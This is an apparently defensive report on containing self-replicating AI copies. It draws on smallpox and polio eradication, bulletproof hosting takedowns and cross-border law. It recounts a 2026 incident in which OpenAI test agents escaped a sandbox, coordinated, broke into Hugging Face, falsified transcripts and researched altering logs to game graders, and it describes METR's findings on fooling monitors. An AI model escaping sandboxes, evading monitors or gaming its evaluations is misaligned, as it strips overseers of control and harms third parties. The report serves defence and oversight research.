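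### How much spread happens before the first sign?

Christophe Fraser and colleagues showed in 2004 that whether isolation and contact tracing can control an outbreak depends largely on two numbers. The first is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each patient infects if nobody intervenes. The second, θ, is the share of those infections that happen before the patient has symptoms.

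Suppose health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. As *Containment, Contact Tracing and Asymptomatic Transmission of Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* explains, this prevents only the infections that would have come later. Each patient still infects Rθ others, so the outbreak shrinks only if

Rθ < 1

Contact tracing can do better because it finds some people before they have symptoms. If tracers find a share c of newly infected people before they infect anyone, the condition becomes

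(1 − c)Rθ < 1

Smallpox easily met the first condition. Patients rarely infected more than three others and were not infectious for roughly the first three days of fever, before the rash. With R at 3, isolation would work even if almost a third of infections happened before symptoms, and for smallpox that share was close to zero.

For an AI copy, R is the number of new copies it would start before losing its machine for ordinary reasons, such as an unpaid bill. The equivalent of a first symptom is the first sign that defenders are watching for. Suppose a copy starts a new one every 7.2 days, the rate behind the five-day doubling time in the hypothetical case of 200 copies, and would last 43 days if left alone, so that R is 6. If it shows no sign for the first 11 days, θ is about 0.25 and Rθ is about 1.5.

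The number of copies would therefore keep growing even if defenders removed every copy at its first sign, so a faster response would not help. To stop the growth, defenders would have to find an earlier sign or use records of each discovered copy's contacts to trace more than a third of new copies before those copies spread. If defenders could detect copies after five days, Rθ would fall to about 0.7 and the population would shrink without any tracing.

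Defenders have to measure θ before they start removing copies. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that the share of spread from people with few symptoms rises as control improves, because isolation prevents later infections. If defenders removed every copy at its first sign, all remaining spread would happen before that sign, even if the outbreak was ending.

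Partial tracing can still help a lot when R is low. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulated bird flu in people, assuming that R was 1.1 and that 40% of infections caused no symptoms. Tracing 40% of contacts, with self-isolation, cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than ten. Filters or data-transfer limits that slowed a replicator could therefore make tracing much more effective.

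### Which advantages would defenders have against AI?

Villagers could recognise smallpox from a picture of the rash. An AI copy has no comparable visible sign, unless it relies on access to a model hosted by a company and that company reads its requests. A copy could also delay conspicuous activity, such as scanning for other machines, until it had quietly started several successors. Unlike the smallpox virus, it could therefore choose to raise θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear.

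Smallpox had no animal reservoir, meaning no other species in which the virus could survive and later return to people. Scientists investigated apparent smallpox viruses from animals in the early 1970s and traced them to laboratory contamination. A replicating AI has several possible reservoirs, since its weights might be in a public model library, on forgotten disks or on servers whose owners ignore takedown requests.

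Immunity from a single successful smallpox vaccination stayed high for at least 10 to 20 years. A software patch may close one flaw permanently, but the Toronto worm could learn to use new ones. Stronger measures, such as requiring a physical security key for every login, might protect an account for longer, but nothing yet makes a machine immune to every kind of intrusion.

Lane describes a 2002 model of a smallpox attack, by Kaplan and colleagues, in which mass vaccination worked better than tracing. The model assumed that tracers would find only half of contacts, that patients would spread the disease before they had symptoms, and that isolation would be imperfect. Lane rejects these assumptions for smallpox, but all three seem realistic for AI copies. Defenders might therefore need to patch and secure machines widely while they search, rather than concentrate on the areas around known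 cases as smallpox workers could.

AI replicators might spread slowly, as smallpox did, at least on household devices. Smallpox took 10 to 12 days to pass from one patient to the next, and outbreaks clustered among people who knew one another. Long-distance spread was still a problem in India, where 18% of the outbreaks that investigators traced in 1974 and 1975 had come from another state or country. An AI copy can start another copy on a different continent as easily as next door. Pursuers may still have a cluster to search, made up of accounts that share a payment card, a stolen password or a record of contact with the copy.

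The virus also could not plan. Some families hid patients, but the campaign could persuade them to cooperate by letting patients stay at home, and it could pay people to report cases. It published its reward and told search workers what to look for. A replicating AI might read such instructions and avoid the listed signs, or send false reports to waste investigators' time. Defenders would have to keep some methods secret, which would make it harder to enlist thousands of helpers.

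Those pursuing a replicating AI would find it much easier to share and search for leads than the smallpox workers did. Tracers in India often had to spell the names of people and villages phonetically, and other teams then struggled to find them. Organisations can pass on an account number or network address without error, and a cloud company can search every account in far less than a week.

### Polio and vaccines that spread

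Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox and is probably a closer comparison for replicating AI. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus has usually infected many people by the time a doctor sees a case, and vaccinating around each case comes too late. The global campaign, which began in 1988 and has still not finished, relies on vaccinating young children repeatedly and on testing sewage for the virus. A positive test shows that someone in the area is infected, but not who. An internet provider that detected suspicious traffic from a neighbourhood could be in a similar position.

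If only one AI copy in 200 did anything that led to a complaint, the hypothetical population of 200 would produce one complaint on average. Defenders who removed only that copy would leave the other 199 running.

Polio workers have also had to fight outbreaks caused by their own vaccine. The oral vaccine contains a live but weakened virus, which vaccinated children can pass to others. This can protect people vaccinators never reach. But where too few people are immune, the weakened virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. In 2016, countries stopped routinely using the oral vaccine against one of the three types of polio because its wild form had disappeared. Vaccine-derived outbreaks of that type continued, and health workers had to use live vaccine against the same type to stop them.

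The oral vaccine spreads as a side effect, but some researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that are designed to spread. A Spanish team tested one on rabbits on a small island around 2000. Supporters argue that nobody can catch and inject every bat or rodent that carries a dangerous virus. Critics reply that a released virus may evolve, infect other species or cross into countries that never agreed to it. Counter-worms such as Welchia have drawn similar objections, and the supporters' argument resembles the case for pursuers that can reach machines nobody manages.

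One compromise is a vaccine that spreads only weakly. If each vaccinated animal passes the vaccine to s others on average, and s is below 1, every animal that researchers vaccinate leads to

1 / (1 − s)

vaccinated animals in total, after which the spread stops. With s at 0.5, the total is two. A hunting program could have a similar limit, but at that level it only doubles its operators' reach, and they would still have to install half of the copies themselves. A limit of 0.9 gives ten times the reach but leaves little room for error, because a small increase in s would let the program spread indefinitely. A virus can evolve past its limit. A program that copies itself exactly cannot, but one that rewrites itself to reach new kinds of machine might.

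### Keeping the number low and proving it is zero

Most of what made the smallpox campaign work could help suppress a replicating AI. Companies could search their own systems on a schedule, report even when they find nothing, and let outsiders check their work. A central group could combine the reports and revise the search instructions. None of this requires a system that enters other people's machines on its own authority.

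The searches would have to be faster. In 1974 and 1975, India detected 57% of outbreaks within 14 days of the first case. That was fast enough against smallpox but would be too slow against AI copies whose number doubles every five days.

Eradication is much less likely to carry over. Lane notes that smallpox could persist for six or more generations in isolated groups of only about 200 people, so searchers had to reach even the most remote places. They also had to show afterwards that they had missed nobody. They looked for pockmarks, which could reveal that smallpox had still been present in a place after officials thought it was gone. In 1978, WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case. People reported many rashes, but none was smallpox, and WHO certified eradication in 1979.

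An unclaimed reward is good evidence that something is gone only if people would recognise it. An AI copy may leave no mark on a machine it has left, and people have no reason to report a stored weights file. The smallpox virus now officially exists only in two guarded laboratories, which is why countries could stop vaccinating. Nobody could lock away the weights of a public model in the same way.

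## Where can copies run beyond the reach of takedown?

People hunting AI copies could not count on getting permission to work in every country where copies were running, as smallpox teams eventually did in every country where the disease remained. In the hypothetical case of 200 copies, 20 ran at a bulletproof host, which would ignore removal requests. Defenders can usually act against such a host through the companies it depends on, although this has often taken months. Copies would be much harder to remove if a government chose to protect them.

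### How bulletproof hosts stay online

A hosting company needs servers, internet addresses and at least one larger "upstream" network to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Many bulletproof hosts own little of this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* (2025) explains that they often rent servers and addresses from legitimate companies, which may not know what the servers are for, and resell them to criminals. They also change customers' addresses frequently and favour countries where the authorities rarely investigate.

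A host that runs its own network can change the identifying number that others can use to block its traffic. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that nine agencies in six countries issued in November, warns that a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move its old addresses to it. Blocking a whole network may also cut off innocent customers, because criminals often spread their servers thinly over several networks.

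Some hosts sell protection against police requests. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) describes an "additional protection plan" that Virtualine introduced in March 2026. If the police sent Virtualine an official request, it would move the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on. A formal request about an AI copy on such a host would therefore help the copy escape takedown.

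### Inside MaxiDed

Dutch and Thai police seized the records of MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses those records to study seven years of MaxiDed's business.

MaxiDed was registered in Dominica and had no network of its own. It ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers from 394 legitimate hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse they would allow. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name, and MaxiDed kept 20% of each sale.

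Protection from takedown was cheap. Physical servers that allowed abuse cost a median of $146 a month, compared with $95 for those that didn't. For virtual servers, the medians were $35 and $25. But customers paid in advance and got no refund if the company that owned the server shut it down. Customers with the riskiest uses rented for about a month at a time and treated the servers as disposable.

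The owners shut down about 19% of the riskiest servers before the lease ended. The median lease was 31 days, so a server would have survived very roughly five months on average if the customer had kept renewing it. The deadline for removing copies that double every five days is 7.2 days. A quiet AI copy might last longer than MaxiDed's servers, since it would attract fewer complaints than an attack on someone's website. But hosting companies might respond faster to a warning about a replicating AI from a source they trusted.

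Noroozian and colleagues looked for weak points in MaxiDed that defenders could attack. Two merchants supplied 89% of the offers that allowed abuse, but nobody outside MaxiDed could have identified them. Fifteen hosting companies owned half of the abuse-friendly servers that MaxiDed sold, but the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. Customers bought only a fifth of the abuse-friendly offers, so losing some suppliers would not have caused a shortage. PayPal became harder for MaxiDed to use from 2015, and MaxiDed increasingly took cryptocurrency instead.

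MaxiDed's most promising weakness was money. It made about $280,000 in seven years, before paying its staff, so even a small rise in costs might have ruined it. However, its owners also ran a file-sharing site that earned them about $4.4 million and used MaxiDed's servers without paying. A host can survive on small profits if its owners need the servers for something else.

### Disconnecting McColo

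Earlier bulletproof hosts were easier to isolate because they kept their criminal customers on one network. McColo, an American host whose operators were in Moscow, housed the command servers of several spam botnets, including Srizbi. In November 2008, the two networks that connected McColo to the internet cut it off.

The bots lost contact with their command servers. Hines (2008), in *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*, reports that FireEye saw over 450,000 of them failing to connect. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* estimates that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60%. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) reports that one internet provider's filter for mail to non-existent addresses went from discarding up to 900,000 messages a day to around 50,000.

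The effect lasted much longer in some places than in others. Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, cites Google data showing that spam returned to its old level after four months. But Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World’s Worst Spamming Botnet*, found that a company in Tokyo was still receiving about half its previous peak after more than four months. Their figures for that company show what had changed:

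| Month | Spam messages | Sent by Srizbi | Sent by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 25.1 million | 11.3 million | 13.7 million |
| January 2009 | 10.9 million | 0.6 million | 10.3 million |
| March 2009 | 13.5 million | 0.2 million | 13.3 million |

By March, spam from other sources was almost back to its level of the previous June, while Srizbi had nearly disappeared. The disconnection therefore did lasting damage to one botnet, but spammers could still use others.

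McColo briefly came back three days after losing its connections, when a reseller linked it to another network, Telia. Telia cut it off within hours, but the bots had already started sending spam again. Spamhaus says many of the command servers had also moved before, from Atrivo, another American host that had gone offline weeks earlier.

The upstream networks could have acted much sooner. Spamhaus and others had been warning about McColo for years, and the networks disconnected it only after the *Washington Post* showed them evidence. An autonomous pursuer could have collected that evidence faster, but nobody needed to break into McColo's servers to stop them.

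### Raids, sanctions and new names

Police can also seize servers. In September 2019, German police raided CyberBunker, a hosting provider in a former NATO bunker. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), a study of the provider's domains and traffic, cites its "Stay Online Policy" and the later charges against eight people. Unlike disconnecting a server, seizing it stops everything running on it, but customers with copies elsewhere can start again.

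Governments have increasingly used sanctions, which make it illegal for companies to do business with a host. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host used by ransomware gangs, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline the same week. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza, in July, and within weeks Aeza began moving its IP addresses to a British company, Hypercore. In November, the three governments sanctioned a third Russian host, Media Land, and acted against Hypercore.

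The head of Media Land is known in criminal forums as Yalishanda. Intel 471's *a new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* lists Yalishanda among the leading hosts and says that many such operators have survived police action.

The case of Stark Industries shows how long sanctions can take to work. The European Union sanctioned Stark's owners on 20 May 2025 for helping Russia's cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026), news of the decision leaked nearly two weeks before the sanctions, and in that time the owners transferred the network to a new Dutch company, WorkTitans. Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise observed a "seamless migration" of the malicious activity. In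 November 2025, six months after the sanctions, WorkTitans and the company that connected it to the internet were the most-used networks in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies.

Dutch investigators finally arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers on 18 May 2026. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026) says investigators believe WorkTitans was a front for the sanctioned owners. The men are presumed innocent, and one had denied knowing about the misuse. WorkTitans told its customers that the data on the seized servers was lost for good.

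Virtualine is the most recent case. Police in several countries began warning it in January 2026 about child abuse material on a customer's server, but it left the server online. In late October, the FBI seized its main domain. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* reports that police also took dozens of physical servers from a data centre in Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers. Virtualine had already traded under at least five other names. Within hours of the seizure, it posted a letter on another domain saying it could rebrand within a day.

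Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026) cites a warning from the analysis company TRM Labs that the FBI's action disrupted Virtualine without shutting it down. But Virtualine's network had become very hard to reach from the rest of the internet. The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their network numbers in the previous year, so upstream pressure is now fairly common.

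The November 2025 guidance is meant to make this pressure more systematic. It suggests that internet providers agree to block a host's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and repeat the block if the host's own suppliers do nothing. Providers would also check new customers' identity and bank details. One aim is to push criminals towards legitimate hosts that respond to complaints. That would help against AI copies too, since those hosts would remove a copy once someone found it.

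### What the law allows across borders

A court order normally has force only in the country where the court sits. To seize a server abroad or get records about it, police usually send a mutual assistance request, which asks the other government to act under its own law. In 2014, a committee of member countries of the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, found that replies commonly took 6 to 24 months.

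The 2001 Budapest Convention provides for round-the-clock contact points and urgent requests to preserve data. It lets police read data stored in another member country without asking that country's government if the data are public or if someone entitled to disclose them consents. It gives no general right to delete a program from a foreign machine, and Russia and China are not members.

The UN General Assembly adopted a broader cybercrime convention in December 2024, and countries began signing it in October 2025. It takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. The convention could eventually give police a formal way to seek help from governments outside the Budapest Convention, but it gives members no right to exercise police powers on one another's territory.

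Governments disagree about whether a state may act remotely on machines in another country. Britain said in 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations that fall short of force or coercive interference. France said a year later that a state's cyberattack on French systems breaches French sovereignty. Police have still acted across borders. In 2019, French police took over a command server of the Retadup botnet and made the malware delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, mostly in Latin America. This was easier to justify than breaking into the computers, because they had contacted the police's server themselves.

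Palisade's chain of copies passed through four countries in less than three hours, although the researchers chose the route. If investigators in a fifth country needed each hosting company's records to find the next machine, three successive treaty requests at six months each would take a year and a half. The investigators could avoid most of this delay by asking the companies to act voluntarily. All the machines in the test belonged to ordinary hosting companies, which can suspend a customer under their own terms.

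### What would a haven offer an AI copy?

A bulletproof host could keep a copy online for longer, but it may not offer the hardware the copy needs. MaxiDed's typical $146 server was far too cheap to include a data-centre GPU. The smallest model that replicated in Palisade's tests ran on one A100, an older GPU that Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100s.

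If a bulletproof host charged 54% more than the normal price, as MaxiDed did for physical servers, running 20 copies of the larger model would cost about $110,000 to $177,000 a month. In 2016, its best year, MaxiDed took in about $61,000 a month from all its customers. The copies would therefore be an unusually large customer, and the host would probably have to rent GPUs from a legitimate company that might ask who was using them. It is unclear how many GPUs bulletproof hosts own.

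Copies that use a model hosted by a company, rather than running the weights themselves, need much less computing power. Twenty virtual servers at MaxiDed's median price would cost $700 a month. But the company could still cut these copies off, so a haven protects them less than it protects copies that run their own weights. A cheap server could also store a larger model's weights without running the model.

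The copies would have to pay for hosting. Virtualine took bitcoin and promised that payments would not be flagged as criminal. But the analysis company Chainalysis linked Virtualine's payment addresses to ransomware groups and criminal forums, and TRM Labs estimated that Virtualine received nearly a fifth of the illicit money going to the bulletproof hosts that TRM tracked. Payments from the 20 copies could also lead investigators to accounts that the replicator used elsewhere.

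Disconnection would affect AI copies differently from McColo's botnets. The bots were outside McColo and stopped sending spam because they no longer received orders. Weight-based copies outside a disconnected host would carry on as before. Copies inside would keep running too, but they would be contained, unable to attack anyone outside, earn money or start copies elsewhere.

Even a short reconnection could undo this. Telia reconnected McColo for only a few hours, but a copy as fast as Palisade's could start another elsewhere in that time. Advance warning would be worse. In the 12 days between the leak and the sanctions on Stark, 20 copies doubling every five days would grow to about 105.

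### When a state shelters the copies

A criminal host depends on suppliers, customers and the tolerance of the local police, whereas a government controls its own police and much of its country's network. A government could also give copies free GPUs and electricity, perhaps to use them for spying or sabotage. It might also refuse foreign takedown requests because it didn't believe the warning or didn't want outsiders inspecting its data centres.

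Copies would be better sheltered in a government's own data centres than with a local host that police ignore. Police inaction makes the host's servers harder to seize, but upstream networks in other countries can still disconnect it. Even Stark, which the European Union linked to Russian intelligence, relied on a Dutch company for its connection, and investigators eventually stopped it there. A government that ran the copies in its own data centres would not depend on such a company. Other countries would have to isolate its whole national network, badly disrupting service for everyone who used it, and the government could still operate through machines abroad.

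But a government that can shelter copies can also remove them. It might agree to do so, even if it refused to let foreigners do it, because copies that nobody controls would threaten its own companies and hospitals. Other governments would then have to judge whether it had kept any, and they could not settle that by inspecting public networks.

### Could a pursuer reach the 20 copies?

Suppose 12 of the 20 copies run on servers resold from legitimate companies, six run on the host's own network in a country with cooperative police, and two run in a country that refuses to act.

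The 12 are easier to reach than they look, because public records show which company holds a server's internet address, even though they often don't show who resold the server. Noroozian and colleagues used such records to identify MaxiDed's suppliers. Defenders who know a copy's address can ask that company to switch the server off, without involving the bulletproof host. This is hard to do quickly enough, since a copy with money can rent another server. Agreements with large hosting companies about what evidence they need to switch off a server would help more than permission to break into it.

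For the six on the host's own network, defenders can ask the upstream networks to disconnect the host while police prepare to seize the servers. The host may keep returning under new names. If each return took three days and the upstream networks needed one day to cut it off again, the host would be connected a quarter of the time.

In the earlier model, in which hosts like this take a tenth of all new copies, the number of copies doubled every 50 days even when defenders removed every other copy instantly. Connecting the hosts only a quarter of the time would lengthen the doubling time to about 200 days, if copies couldn't spread inside the hosts' own networks while disconnected. Almost a year passed between the sanctions on Stark and the seizure of its servers. In that time, 20 copies would grow to about 3,000 if the hosts were always connected, but only about 70 if they were connected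 a quarter of the time. Fast disconnection could therefore make a slow police investigation workable.

That leaves the two copies in the country that refuses to act. A pursuer could try to enter their servers without permission, and this is the strongest case for using one in the example. It would still need a way in, and the host could restore a copy from a backup. The country's government might also be unable to tell the pursuer from a spying operation or the start of an attack. If the government retaliated, pursuing two copies could lead to a much larger conflict.

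Political leaders could approve a single operation against two known servers without giving any software standing authority. A pursuer could also follow a copy that moved during the operation. But the next server might be in a third country, and a government would have good reason to decide for itself whether to enter it. If approval took a day, a copy as fast as Palisade's could have moved again by then. Defenders could prepare for that by filtering traffic from the two servers before they acted, and by agreeing with other countries in advance on how to remove any copy that got out.

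## How were AI agents that acted without permission caught in 2026?

Before defenders can disconnect a host or ask a foreign government for help, someone has to notice the intruding AI and find out who is running it. In the best-documented real case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model library Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face cut them off about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, but another week passed before anyone knew they were OpenAI's. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about its agents in June, and staff had let the tests continue.

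### From a package store to Hugging Face

The agents in the July attack were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet, and switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in earlier training runs had discovered in May that they could use the store to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

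Impossible tasks encouraged this. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | An OpenAI team, at around the same time | Agents kept their access to the store |
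| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store and scanned the network | A monitoring tool, on 27 June | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Monitoring systems, on 5 July | Staff rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through a new flaw | Nobody at OpenAI until 19 July | Tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | Hugging Face cut them off and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
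| 19 July | Took control of machines in OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the tests the same day |

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their secrets. At 16:07 UTC, an agent ran its first command on one of those servers, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

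The attack involved far more agents than either company first reported. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so could have made them fail their own tasks.

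OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had found a way to generate correct answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

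### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that matter. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the break-in. The disclosure came out on a Thursday and dates the discovery to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, 46 hours after the first command.

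The system could have raised the alarm sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly explains that each early probe looked too minor to pass on to a person. The attack also peaked on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

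Hugging Face may not have ended the attack alone. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they could not determine. But until Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, new agents could have used them.

AI was most useful in working out what had happened. Hugging Face used analysis agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The attackers had encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face could recover after reproducing the encryption key.

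SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not distinguish leftover test code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Wiping a machine was safer than trusting a reconstruction of what the agents had done to it. The SANS account, written by a co-author of an industry post-mortem, also recommends planting fake credentials and servers, because AI agents have trouble telling them from real ones. Any use of a fake credential is a strong sign of an intruder, whereas a single network scan is not.

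Most of this work took place on Hugging Face's own machines. A possible exception involved a server that the agents had broken into and used as a base, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this server during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". If Hugging Face entered the server without the customer's permission, this was the closest the response came to pursuit. Hugging Face used the logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, but it could also have asked Modal or the customer for the logs.

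### Why OpenAI took longer

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the company's agents began reaching the internet. The alert concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, not the attack on Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

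Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a storage service, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines.

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, it had also seen the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package store. Either company could have discovered this link by phone or email at any time after 13 July if it had known whom to ask. A pursuer following the agents back from Hugging Face would have reached the Modal server first, and would then have had to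 get into OpenAI's network.

Better detection alone might not have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, responders correctly traced a network scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, other responders found that the agents had taken control of the store, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand why the message board mattered.

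OpenAI has since introduced monitors that read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a system that ends tests automatically when nobody responds. These rules let people approve a response in advance, but they apply only to OpenAI's own machines.

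OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible but easier to make in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response or its planned remedies. The detection times in this case therefore come largely from the two companies.

Agents might also tamper with the evidence that monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, for example by making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use records that the agents could not access.

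### How the agents regained access

OpenAI's clean-up in early July kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Staff brought a rebuilt package store online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July with the known flaws blocked, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July. Later that day, they started a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders. The model that did this had trained while the earlier board existed, and deleting the old messages could not remove what it had learned.

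On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and some code that the earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to give themselves administrator access again, so no hidden program had to survive the clean-up for them to get back in.

OpenAI then had trouble finding every running version of its own model. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model family responsible for most of the attack. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found and shut down another version, which had been doing little. OpenAI owned the hardware, held the records and needed nobody's permission, so defenders searching several companies for copies that were doing little would probably take longer.

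### What METR expected in May

METR's frontier risk report warned of small rogue deployments, but METR thought they would struggle to survive an investigation. David Rein, who worked on the report, spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a malicious Claude might start such a deployment (Wiblin, 2026). He found gaps that could let an agent run roughly one copy of an existing leading model on unmonitored cloud machines.

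Some monitoring was easy to evade. Changing one setting made an agent's traffic much less likely to be checked, although Anthropic fixed this within a day. Simple tricks reliably fooled the AI that reviewed agents' work, even when Rein warned it about them. However, the models were very bad at using these tricks. For example, they tried to hide messages in Base64, a standard encoding that the monitoring AI can read. When METR asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell 16 effective evasion strategies from 16 ineffective ones, they did little better than guessing.

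Rein estimated that a Claude agent taking repeated rogue actions would be caught within days, or at most weeks. The agent would have to keep its credentials working, create backups and communicate with them while leaving consistent traces in cloud logs and bills. At Anthropic and OpenAI, it would also need two people's approval to access a model's weights. It might also struggle to pay for its own computing. In a separate test, Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days to make money, and earned nothing in any of four runs.

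The July incident partly supports this estimate. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert a day after the agents took over the package store in June. But the alert did not stop them, and unauthorised internet access recurred in different tests over about eight weeks. There were also many more agents than in a single hidden deployment, and by sharing discoveries they achieved things that none could have managed alone. Hundreds of cooperating copies might recover from mistakes that would expose a single copy, but they would also create more traffic for defenders to notice.

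### Were these agents "rogue"?

Accounts of the incident describe the agents' intentions differently. Fortune (2026) argues that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, treats the episode as an accident.

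The transcripts strongly suggest that the agents understood what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to delete or alter the records of their own actions. However, OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic graders. The agents seem to have knowingly broken rules only to get a good score. They were "rogue" in the sense of acting without authorisation, but the evidence that they sought independence from their developer is much weaker.

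Calling the agents "rogue" also affects who gets the blame. It can make OpenAI sound like another victim, although the company set the tasks, turned off safeguards and kept the tests running after the June alert. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet, and asks why OpenAI does not face charges under American computer-crime law. One of the independent investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence.

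Whether the agents would resist removal matters more to defenders than their motives. The agents created extra accounts and backup routes into machines, which made them harder to remove. But OpenAI's report contains no evidence that they tried to keep themselves running after their tests ended.

### The off switch stayed with OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face, but they did not escape from OpenAI's control. Their models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents left scripts at Hugging Face that checked a public dataset for new orders every five seconds. One group of scripts could restart itself across 11 machines, according to noze. The scripts still depended on the agents at OpenAI for orders, so they were more like a botnet with a command server than copies of the AI.

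OpenAI could therefore end the attack by stopping its own tests, much as a model company can cut off an access-based replicator. Anthropic could presumably do the same when its models breached three organisations during security tests. None of these cases required anyone to pursue independent copies.

The delays still give some idea of how defenders might have fared against copies. Hugging Face's two days would have met the 7.2-day deadline for copies that double every five days, but OpenAI's eleven and a half days would have missed it. If copies doubled every 50 minutes, one could have become about 100 in the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert and its first attempt to stop the tests.

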